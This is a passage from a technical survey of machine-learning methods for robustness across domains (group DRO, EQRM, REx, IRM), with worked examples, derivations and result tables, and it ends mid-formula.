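Part of group DRO's advantage over pooling comes simply from giving small groups more weight. Sagawa and colleagues checked this by drawing training examples from every group equally often, and tuning all the methods over the same range of penalties and stopping points. Worst-group test accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Pooled training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
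|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling alone accounted for 24.3 of the 27.7 points gained on Waterbirds and 35.5 of the 41.1 on CelebA. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than pooling, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group. Group DRO's changing weights made a real difference on that dataset.

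In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) balanced classes and groups by either discarding or reweighting examples. This matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. The results for EIIL are consistent with this, since it beat pooling on Waterbirds only when domain labels were available for validation.

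*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to make group sizes equal can reduce the worst group's error for support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. When the features have heavy tails, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these shift the boundary in the large group's favour. Equal group sizes remove that advantage. But smaller samples also have drawbacks, and in the chest X-ray experiments, balancing the disease rates often made results worse.

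Last-layer retraining needs even less balanced data. The method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trains a network on the pooled data, then refits only its last layer on a small set with equal groups. The idea is that pooled training already learns the wanted features but gives them too little weight. Refitting the last layer can't recover a feature that the rest of the network never learned. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

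Balancing and group DRO both assume that the distribution within each group stays the same between training and test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) broke this assumption on Waterbirds by changing the mix of species within the minority group, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method, which also guards against shifts within each group, held up better.

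### When the worst domain is only noisy

When a domain has a high loss, noise weighting lowers its weight and group DRO raises it. In the example with noise variances of 1 and 20, noise weighting gives the noisy domain about 5% of the weight. Group DRO gives it all the weight, because no estimate can bring its squared error much below 20. With unlimited data, both would find the correct mean. With $n$ measurements per domain, the group DRO estimate has a variance of about $20/n$, roughly 21 times that of noise weighting.

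Whether to raise or lower a group's weight depends on why its loss is high. A network trained on the pooled data does badly on waterbirds on land because it relies on the background, and lowering that group's weight would reinforce this reliance. In the MNIST experiment with flipped labels, raising the weight of the noisy half would push the network to fit wrong labels. The loss alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so one also needs to know how much of it a better model could remove.

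Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, build this into the objective. They replace each domain's risk by its regret, the excess over the lowest risk that any model in the class $\mathcal{H}$ can reach in that domain:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\;\max_e\;\Big[R_e(f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal{H}}R_e(f')\Big]$$

Their example has two domains and a model that outputs a single number. In one domain the true value is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The loss is squared error, and the model can choose between only two outputs.

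| Output | Risk, constant domain | Risk, coin-flip domain | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO chooses 0.6, which is above both true means. This lowers the risk in the coin-flip domain by only 0.03, because most of the risk there is unavoidable, and makes the error in the constant domain much larger. Minimizing regret chooses 0.3. If any output were allowed, group DRO would choose 0.5, the mean of the coin-flip domain, and minimizing regret would still choose 0.3, halfway between the two means.

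Regret isn't always the better criterion, and Agarwal and Zhang themselves give a counterexample. Suppose model A has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in two domains, model B has 0.51 and 0.4, and model C has 0 and 1. C sets the baseline for the first domain at zero, so the worst regret is 0.5 for A and 0.51 for B. Minimax regret therefore picks A, even though B is far better in the second domain and almost as good in the first. Group DRO picks B. This could easily happen when a model overfits one domain and makes the achievable risk there look lower than it is.

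The baselines also take work to compute, because each requires estimating the best possible model for one domain. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) offers faster algorithms for the objective, which it renames to avoid confusion with "regret" in online learning.

### Maximin aggregation

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014) had already used a simpler baseline in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*. They studied linear regression in which the coefficients differ between groups of observations, and looked for the single set of coefficients that explains the most variance in the worst group. Explained variance is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero, where zero is the average response. Label noise adds the same amount to both errors, so it cancels in the difference, and there is no need to estimate the best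 model for each group.

Their example has two independent inputs with unit variance. The first has a coefficient of 1 everywhere, and the second has a coefficient $\eta$ that varies evenly between −4 and 6. Pooling gives coefficients of $(1,1)$, which explain a variance of $2\eta$. This averages 2 but falls to −8 at $\eta=-4$, much worse than predicting zero. The maximin solution is $(1,0)$, which explains a variance of 1 for every $\eta$.

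In general, if the inputs have the same covariance in every group, the solution is the weighted average of the groups' coefficients that lies closest to zero, with distance measured by that covariance. *Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014) estimates this average by fitting a regression to each group separately, then choosing the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the combined predictions as small as possible. An effect that all groups share remains in any such average, while effects with opposite signs can cancel. Equal weights would keep part of an effect that is strong in one group and absent elsewhere.

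Adding a group can only leave the maximin solution unchanged or move it closer to zero, so one outlying source cannot pull the estimate far away. The drawback is that the method can easily end up predicting nothing, because the solution is zero whenever some weighted average of the groups' coefficients is zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann interpret a zero solution as a warning that an ordinary regression on the pooled data would probably mislead.

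They illustrated the method by predicting the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from 60 recent price changes. Ordinary least squares, fitted to more than half a million observations, worked well early in the training period and much worse on later data. The maximin estimator, with the training period split into three blocks, performed about equally well throughout. The example uses one time series and a rather arbitrary choice of three blocks, so it illustrates the method's purpose more than how often it helps.

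### Targeting a quantile of the risks

Another way to soften group DRO is to limit how far the group weights can move from being equal. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) learns that limit and evaluates the result by the largest validation loss among the groups.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, change the objective itself. They treat training and target domains as random draws from one population of domains, and look for a model whose risk is low in most of that population:

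$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_e\big(R_e(\theta)\le t\big)\ge\alpha$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, a new domain has at least a 90% chance of a risk no higher than $t$. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ minimizes the median risk, and $\alpha=1$ returns to minimizing the worst-case risk. A single very noisy domain among a hundred has little influence at $\alpha=0.9$, but could determine the whole solution under group DRO. However, the model may do arbitrarily badly on the remaining tenth of domains. If these are always the same few hospitals, the guarantee does not protect their patients.

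Eastwood and colleagues tested their algorithm, EQRM, on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap pictures from 243 training cameras and 48 unseen test cameras. The table gives the risk across test cameras.

| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

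Group DRO did worse than pooling even on the worst test camera, the case it is meant to improve. The worst training camera was evidently a poor guide to the worst unseen one. EQRM did better than pooling on all three measures. Its lower mean is surprising for a method aimed at the tail, and the researchers suggest that the 48 test cameras may be too few or may not represent the same population as the training cameras. Low values of $\alpha$ worked badly, with the mean rising to 2.03 at $\alpha=0.25$.

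On OGB-MolPCBA, a collection of molecules, EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ cut the worst test-domain risk from 16.04 to 7.16 and left the mean almost unchanged (0.053, against 0.051 for pooling). But the domains contain fewer than four molecules on average, so the worst risk may depend on very few molecules. The published quantiles for group DRO on this dataset are identical to those for iWildCam and don't fit the reported mean, so they are probably a copying error.

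Estimating a quantile precisely takes many domains, and with only two or three, $\alpha$ is not a reliable probability. EQRM fits a smooth distribution to the training risks that extends beyond the largest of them. If the distribution is Gaussian, the estimated quantile is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation that grows with $\alpha$.

This is enough to change which rule is chosen on Colored MNIST. With error rates as the risks, the colour rule has a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 7.1 points across the two training domains, and the digit rule has 25% and 0. The digit rule has the lower estimated quantile once the multiple of the standard deviation exceeds 1.41, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.92. EQRM reached 71.4% test accuracy when it started from a network already trained on the pooled data, and 53.4% when it started from random weights. Group DRO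 reached 29.0% and 27.3% from the same two starting points. A network given only grey digits reached 72.1%.

EQRM succeeds here because a high $\alpha$ penalizes any difference between the training risks. The probabilistic guarantee can't explain this success, because a test domain where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time is not a typical draw from a population that produced domains with 80% and 90% agreement.

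## Equalizing risk across domains (REx)

Risk extrapolation (REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, directly penalizes differences between the training risks, which EQRM penalizes only indirectly. REx is meant for target domains that vary in the same way as the training domains, but further. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in another, REx should also protect against domains where they agree 70% or 10% of the time. For any fixed model, the risk on Colored MNIST is a linear function of this agreement rate, so a model with equal risks at 90% and 80% has the same risk at 10%.

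Lowering the training risks can conflict with equalizing them, because improving the easiest domain widens the gap between it and the others.

### From group DRO to negative weights

Minimax REx keeps group DRO's requirement that the weights add up to 1, but lets each weight fall to a chosen minimum $\lambda_{\min}$, which may be negative. With $m$ training domains, its objective is

$$R_{\text{MM}}(\theta)=\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\;\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_e R_e(\theta).$$

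To find the maximum, write each risk as $R_e=R_{\max}-d_e$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest risk and $d_e\ge 0$. Because the weights add up to 1, the sum equals $R_{\max}-\sum_e\lambda_e d_e$. It is largest when every domain except the worst has the smallest weight allowed. The worst domain then has the remaining weight, $1-(m-1)\lambda_{\min}$, so

$$R_{\text{MM}}(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta).$$

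At $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$, the first term vanishes and the objective is the average risk. At $\lambda_{\min}=0$, it is group DRO. As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, the objective grows without limit unless all the risks are equal.

The table compares two models in three domains. Model A has the risks from the group DRO example (0.2, 0.4 and 0.9), and model B has a risk of 0.95 in every domain.

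| $\lambda_{\min}$ | Weights for model A | Objective, model A | Objective, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| −1 | −1, −1, 3 | 2.1 | 0.95 |

With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, minimax REx selects model B, although B is worse in every training domain. This choice makes sense only if the differences between A's training risks predict much larger differences in other domains.

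Risk is an average over a distribution, so a weighted sum of risks is the risk on the same weighted sum of distributions. With non-negative weights, that sum is a mixture of the training domains. A negative weight subtracts part of one domain, which exaggerates its difference from the others. In Colored MNIST, a weight of 8 on the first training domain and −7 on the second gives a color-label agreement rate of 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, the same as in the test domain.

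Weights of 11 and −10 would give a rate of −20%, which no domain can have. Krueger and colleagues call the result a quasiprobability distribution, because its values add up to 1 but some are negative. Training with a very negative $\lambda_{\min}$ therefore protects partly against targets that cannot exist. It can also make the extrapolated risks non-convex even when the original risks are convex, in which case the convergence proof for group DRO no longer applies.

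REx extrapolates only in the directions in which the training domains differ, and $m$ domains differ in at most $m-1$ independent directions. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) also notes that REx's performance depends on how diverse the training domains are.

These directions can include changes in how often each input occurs. In an example adapted from Krueger and colleagues, a model has to guess whether the next input is "cheap" or "costly". Wrongly guessing "costly" has a loss of 1, and wrongly guessing "cheap" has a loss of 4. Costly inputs make up 5% of one training domain and 10% of the other. Pooled training and group DRO both produce a model that always guesses "cheap", with risks of 0.2 and 0.4. The risks are equal only if the model guesses "costly" 80% of the time, which raises both to 0.8. This is clearly worse in both training domains, but the risk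 stays at 0.8 for every possible mix of inputs, whereas always guessing "cheap" would have a risk of 4 in a domain where every input is costly.

### Penalizing the variance

Krueger and colleagues use minimax REx mainly to explain the idea. For practical use they recommend V-REx, which adds the variance of the training risks to their sum:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta)=\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

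Setting $\beta=0$ gives pooled training with equal weight on each domain, and a very large $\beta$ makes equalizing the risks the only goal. The variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of risks. With two domains, minimax REx is equivalent to the same objective with the absolute difference in place of the squared difference.

V-REx can also produce negative weights. In a gradient step, the gradient from domain $e$ has the weight

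$$1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R_e-\bar R\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the training risks. For risks of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and $\beta=10$, the weights are −1, 0.33 and 3.67. The first domain's contribution to the step pushes its own loss up. This happens for any $\beta$ above 5 in this example.

Raising the risk on the easiest domain is sometimes necessary. In Colored MNIST, the second training domain is easier because colour predicts the label more reliably there, so a network that stops using colour will do worse in that domain. But a domain may also be easy because its labels are cleaner or its examples simpler, and then raising its risk only makes the model worse.

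V-REx was also more stable in the researchers' experiments. Its domain weights change gradually, whereas those of minimax REx jump whenever a different domain becomes the worst. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) give the same explanation for their results in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, where they applied both formulas to the IRM penalty instead of the risks. That penalty measures how far one shared classifier is from optimal in each domain.

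In linear models with ten parameters, the minimax version did better than the variance version. In one setting, it cut the error in the causal coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22, while the variance version cut it to 0.50. With a ResNet-18 network on four image datasets, the variance version raised IRM's average accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, and the minimax version lowered it to 68.0%. Most of the variance version's gain came from Colored MNIST. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the variance version reached 75.9%, below the 76.7% of pooled training.

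The timing of the penalty matters as much as its form. Krueger and colleagues first train with a weak penalty, then sharply increase its relative weight after about 100 passes through the data. A strong penalty at the start pushes the network towards a constant guess, which makes it hard to learn useful features. If the increase comes too late, the network has already memorized the training examples, which undermines the penalty just as it undermines group DRO. A network trained long enough on the pooled data satisfies the penalty by memorizing, while still relying on colour.

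On Colored MNIST, the best moment was when training accuracy began to rise above accuracy on held-out data with the same average correlation between colour and label. This rule came from the same runs that illustrate it, so it needs testing on another task.

The size of $\beta$ is also hard to choose. *RVPO* (2026) penalizes the variance between reward objectives in language-model training, not between domains. In its experiments, performance on a medical benchmark did not rise or fall steadily as the penalty coefficient grew. Each setting had only one run, so some of the variation may be noise.

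### When equal risks identify the causes

Under strong assumptions, a model with equal risks must rely on the direct causes of the label. Krueger and colleagues prove this for linear systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise. The assumptions are:

- The inputs include every direct cause of the label.
- The domains come from interventions on the inputs, which set an input to some value regardless of its usual causes. No intervention changes how the label arises from its own causes.
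- The noise in the label is equally large whatever the inputs.

Suppose the training domains include three interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different value. Then, by the theorem, a linear model with the same mean squared error in every domain must have the causal coefficients.

The proof shows why three are enough. Let the label be $Y=\gamma^\top X+\varepsilon$ and let the model predict $b^\top X$. The difference between label and prediction is $\sum_i\alpha_iX_i+\varepsilon$, where $\alpha_i=\gamma_i-b_i$. If some coefficients are wrong, choose an input $X_j$ with a wrong coefficient that has no influence on the other inputs with wrong coefficients. Fixing $X_j$ at the value $x$ then leaves the distribution of the remaining terms, $S$, unchanged. The risk is

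$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_jx+S)^2\big]=\alpha_j^2x^2+2\alpha_j\mathbb{E}[S]\,x+\mathbb{E}[S^2].$$

This is a quadratic function of $x$, so it takes any given value at no more than two points. Two interventions on either side of the minimum could have the same risk by coincidence, but three cannot. So $\alpha_j$ must be zero, which contradicts the choice of $X_j$. The causal model has equal risks because its only error is $\varepsilon$.

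REx requires only the average size of the errors to match across domains, whereas invariant causal prediction, an earlier method, requires their whole distribution to match. Its data requirements are still severe, since a table with 20 input columns would need 60 domains, each with one column held constant. Data from different hospitals or camera locations doesn't provide anything like these domains.

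A second theorem drops the linearity assumption and allows any loss for which the true probabilities are the uniquely best prediction. If a model's prediction for some input $x$ differs from the causal model's, the model has higher risk than the causal model in the domain where every example has input $x$. But this theorem requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs, which is an infinite set of domains. Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into how REx relates to causality.

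### Colored MNIST and its variants

On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues kept the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM and replaced only the penalty. The table gives their accuracies.

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Minimax REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
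| Network given only grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Compared with pooling, V-REx lost about 16 points of training accuracy and gained more than 50 points of test accuracy. Group DRO did little better than pooling. The differences among V-REx, IRM and minimax REx are small compared with the reported uncertainty, which is 2.5 points for IRM.

The paper marks which results came from tuning on the test set. Those results show that suitable settings exist, but someone without target data might not find them. When the researchers chose settings using only the training domains, V-REx reached 52.1% on a benchmark version of the task and pooled training reached 52.0%.

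Krueger and colleagues also built three variants that add covariate shift. In the first, the training domains have different proportions of low and high digits, which also changes how common each label is. In the second, the mix of digits within each class differs between domains. In the third, each colour comes in two versions, and the domains differ in how often each version occurs. V-REx beat IRM in all three, as one would expect from a method that responds to any difference in risk.

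The researchers tested whether poor settings explained IRM's results by trying 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, no combination got IRM above 50% accuracy, while REx exceeded 50% in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials in the three variants. So REx can solve some problems that IRM can't, but most settings still fail. Where the training domains were more alike, REx succeeded less often than IRM. It more often learned a degenerate rule, such as predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests, which performs badly in training but well at test.

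### Control tasks with misleading observations

The same researchers tested REx on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, where an agent learns movements such as walking or spinning an object. They added noise to the agent's observation of its state and appended noise-free copies of one or two of the state's components, multiplied by 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 3 in the test domain. The agent learned partly by predicting its next three rewards. The copies predict those rewards better because they contain no noise, but their relation to the rewards changes with the multiplier.

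The researchers chose the penalty's strength and timing on a third task, in which the agent swings up and balances a pole on a cart. Averaged over ten runs per task, REx outperformed IRM and pooled training on both test tasks, walking and spinning. This is better evidence than the main Colored MNIST result because the tuning used a different task. However, the multipliers 1, 2 and 3 match the central assumption of REx exactly, since the target continues the trend in the training domains.

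An experiment with real financial data was less encouraging. Krueger and colleagues used 37 financial indicators to predict whether a company's value would rise or fall the following year, and treated each year from 2014 to 2018 as a domain. Across 20 choices of training, validation and test years, average accuracy was 55.5% for REx, 55.3% for IRM and 54.6% for pooled training, and the differences are not statistically significant.

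### Unequal noise

REx fails when some domains have noisier labels than others. The cause is clear in a small linear model with one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$ of the label:

$$Y=wX_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=vY+N_2$$

Let $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ be the variances of $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$, which are independent and have mean zero. A model that predicts $aX_1+bX_2$ has the risk

$$\big(a+w(bv-1)\big)^2\sigma_1^2+(bv-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2.$$

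If only $\sigma_2$ differs between domains, the risks are equal only when $b=0$, and the best choice is then $a=w$, which is the causal model. If only $\sigma_Y$ differs, the risks are equal only when $b=1/v$, and the best choice is then $a=0$. The resulting model ignores the cause and predicts entirely from the effect, because the penalty, as designed, equalizes risks even when they ought to differ.

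The experiments match this calculation. In one variant where the label noise differs between domains, REx had a mean squared error of 19.15 in the coefficients of the non-causal inputs, compared with 0.10 for IRM. IRM does better because it requires only that the expected label given the features stay the same across domains, so the amount of noise can vary.

Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for noise by subtracting each domain's label variance from its risk. This reduced the error from 19.15 to 1.04, still ten times that of IRM, and made REx much worse in the variants with equal noise. This is probably because the label variance includes the part that $X_1$ explains, $w^2\sigma_1^2$. When the spread of $X_1$ differs between domains, subtracting the label variance makes the causal model's adjusted risks unequal.

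A better correction would subtract only the unavoidable part of the risk, as minimax regret does. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) supports this in a different problem, compressing data from several domains into a few dimensions. When the noise differed between domains, minimizing the worst regret gave a lower worst-case error than minimizing the worst-case error directly on the training data. With this correction, REx would require estimating a baseline for each domain, which is also a difficulty for minimax regret.

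### Later tests of the variance penalty

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, show that V-REx shrinks a model's reliance on a shortcut but doesn't remove it at any finite penalty. A simplified version of their argument uses one shortcut feature with a small weight $b$ in the model. Using the feature lowers the average risk by roughly $cb$, where $c$ measures how well it predicts the label in training. The risks in the separate domains also move apart in proportion to $b$, so their variance grows only as $b^2$. For a small enough $b$, the gain is always larger than the penalty. Minimizing

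$$-cb+\tfrac12qb^2+\beta sb^2$$

gives $b=c/(q+2\beta s)$, where $q$ is the average squared size of the feature and $s$ is the variance of $c$ across domains. Doubling a large $\beta$ roughly halves $b$ but never makes it zero. The argument requires that a model which ignores its inputs has the same risk in every domain.

Their experiments with synthetic data fit this prediction, in a model simple enough to analyse exactly and in small neural networks. V-REx reduced the shortcut gradually, while methods that match the average features across domains eliminated it at a finite penalty strength. With 256 examples per domain instead of 8,192, the penalties began to damage the stable feature earlier, presumably because chance differences made it look unstable. Remaining reliance on colour might also explain part of the gap between V-REx and the grey-digit network on Colored MNIST.

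*Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) tests REx, IRM and a related method on regression problems, where models predict how much energy a block of uneven material stores when stretched. In one dataset, the stiffest parts of the block have a stiffness of 100 or 90 in training and 75 or 50 at test, so the test data continue the trend in the training data, as REx assumes. Across six datasets with different kinds of shift, the three methods beat pooled training in most cases. The paper still identifies a strong need for methods that work across several kinds of shift.

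The variance penalty did badly in a recent test on language models. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-14B to respond consistently when the same request appears in different forms. A program can check the answers to some forms, such as multiple-choice questions, but open-ended forms rely on another model's judgement, which is noisier and easier to exploit. They treated each form as a domain and added the V-REx penalty to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

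They argue that the checkable forms are easier to learn, so the penalty closes the gap partly by making the model worse at them. Their alternative, anchor invariance regularization (AIR), uses the risk on the checkable form as a fixed reference:

$$\sum_{c\ne\text{anchor}}\big(R_c(\theta)-\tau\big)^2,\qquad \tau=\text{the current value of } R_{\text{anchor}}(\theta)$$

Training treats $\tau$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the penalty can raise or lower the open-ended risks but does not directly affect the reliable one.

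The table gives the share of requests for which the model answered every form correctly. The new prompts come from different generating models and procedures than the familiar ones.

| Task and prompts | GRPO alone | With V-REx | With AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Safety, new | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral reasoning, familiar | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Moral reasoning, new | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
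| Mathematics, familiar | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Mathematics, new | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

V-REx did little harm in mathematics, where a program can check most forms. This supports the researchers' explanation, but an overly strong variance penalty could also lower accuracy, and the table does not separate the two causes. Unlike V-REx, AIR requires someone to decide in advance which domain to trust.

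## Requiring one classifier to be optimal in every domain (IRM)

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) avoids REx's trouble with unequal label noise by comparing the best predictions across domains rather than the sizes of the errors. It grew out of invariant causal prediction, a statistical method for tables with relatively few columns.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causes. If nothing interferes with the way the direct causes produce the label, the distribution of the label given all of those causes is the same in every domain, whatever happens to the other variables. The property can fail if one leaves out a cause or includes an effect of the label. Their method therefore tests every subset of the inputs. The faster of their two versions works as follows:

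1. Fit one linear regression of the label on the subset, using the data from all domains.
2. Test whether the residuals (label minus prediction) have the same mean and variance in each domain as in the others, with a correction for the number of tests.
3. Reject the subset if the resulting p-value is below a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every subset that survives.

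With a valid test, the probability of reporting any variable that isn't a direct cause is at most $\alpha$. This is because the test keeps the true set of causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it does, a variable outside that set cannot be in every subset the test keeps.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with gene activity data from normal yeast cells and from cells in which biologists had disabled a gene. The activity of another gene, YMR321C, varies more in the altered cells, so the empty subset fails. The difference is no longer significant given the activity of a third gene, YPL273W, so that gene is a plausible cause.

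If the domains are too similar, the empty subset is not ruled out and the method returns no causes. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the method can identify every direct cause from one domain with no intervention plus one domain per input, in which an intervention fixes only that input, at a value other than its usual mean. For 20 inputs, that is 21 domains, compared with 60 in the corresponding theorem for REx.

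Searching over subsets of variables is the main obstacle to using the method on images. Each extra variable doubles the number of subsets, so 20 variables give about a million and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit give about $10^{236}$. With 50 variables, assuming at most three are causes cuts the number to 20,876, but no such assumption makes sense for pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues also argue that pixels are the wrong variables to test, because the causal relations hold between the objects in front of the camera.

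They give a second objection in a small example. An input $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label is $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$ with the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, and a second input is $X_2=Y+\text{noise}$ with variance 1. One domain has $\sigma^2=10$ and the other $\sigma^2=20$. Least squares gives these coefficients:

| Inputs in the regression | Domain with $\sigma^2=10$ | Domain with $\sigma^2=20$ |
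|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$, the cause, has the same coefficient in both domains. But its residual variance is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so invariant causal prediction rejects it. Given enough data, the method also rejects every other subset of the predictors.

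### The IRM objective

IRM replaces the choice of a subset with a learned representation $\Phi$, a function that turns the input into a set of features. A classifier $w$ then makes the prediction $w(\Phi(x))$. (The term covers the last layer in regression problems too.) Arjovsky and colleagues define the objective as

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every training domain } e.$$

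Under this constraint, no other classifier on the same features has lower risk in any training domain. For squared error and log loss, the best classifier outputs the expected label given the features, so the constraint holds exactly when $\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$ is the same in every domain for each value $h$ that the domains share. In the example above, $\Phi(X)=X_1$ satisfies this despite the unequal noise. IRM minimizes the sum of risks to rule out useless solutions such as a constant representation.

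The problem has two levels, because checking one candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier in each domain. Training a neural network changes its features at every step, so exact checking would mean solving a small training problem for each domain thousands of times.

### From IRM to IRMv1

The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. The squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each domain would be a poor penalty because it can jump at the solution, and gradient descent can't follow the jump. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$. As $c$ shrinks, the best classifier needs an ever larger coefficient on the second feature, so the distance grows without limit. At $c=0$, where the representation is invariant, the distance drops to zero.

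For linear regression, Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations that define the least-squares solution. That penalty is smooth, but it has a loophole: multiplying the features by a small number and dividing the classifier by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged and brings the penalty close to zero. Fixing the classifier closes the loophole. Any non-zero classifier will do, since the representation can absorb the difference, and for linear models a single number is enough. The classifier becomes $w=1$ and $\Phi$ becomes the whole model:

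$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right|^2\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary training objective, the sum of the domain risks. The derivative in the second term measures how fast the risk in domain $e$ would change if all the model's outputs were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. If the derivative is zero and the loss is convex, no rescaling of the outputs would lower the risk in that domain. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes departures from this condition, and $\lambda=0$ gives pooled training with equal weight on each domain.

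Colored MNIST illustrates the two terms. Suppose labels, colours and digit classes are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is half the squared error. The average product of colour and label is 0.6 in the first training domain and 0.8 in the second. The average product of digit class and label is 0.5 in both. The best rule that uses only colour outputs 0.7 times the colour, and its two risks add up to 0.51. The best rule that uses only the digit outputs 0.5 times the digit class, and its risks add up to 0.75. The colour rule's outputs are too large in the first domain and too small in the second, so its derivatives are $+0.07$ and $-0.07$. Both derivatives are zero for the digit rule. The colour rule's penalties add up to 0.0098, so the digit rule has the lower objective when $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.5.

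When the derivative is estimated from a small random batch, squaring it adds the variance of the noise to the penalty on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the derivatives from two independent batches, which makes the estimate unbiased.

With squared loss, the linear predictors that satisfy IRMv1's condition in one domain form an ellipsoid, and the solutions for several domains are the points where the ellipsoids intersect. These points include the zero predictor and may form disconnected sets, so the result can depend on where training starts, however the batches are chosen.

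### The linear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in a linear setting, invariance across enough training domains implies invariance across all domains. The label is $Y=\gamma\cdot Z_1+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of the hidden variables $Z_1$. The inputs $X$ are $d$ linear mixtures of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$, which may correlate with the label in any way. It must be possible to recover $Z_1$ from $X$.

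Suppose a linear representation of rank $r$ (it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs) satisfies the IRM constraint in the training domains. The constraint then holds in every domain if there are more than

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

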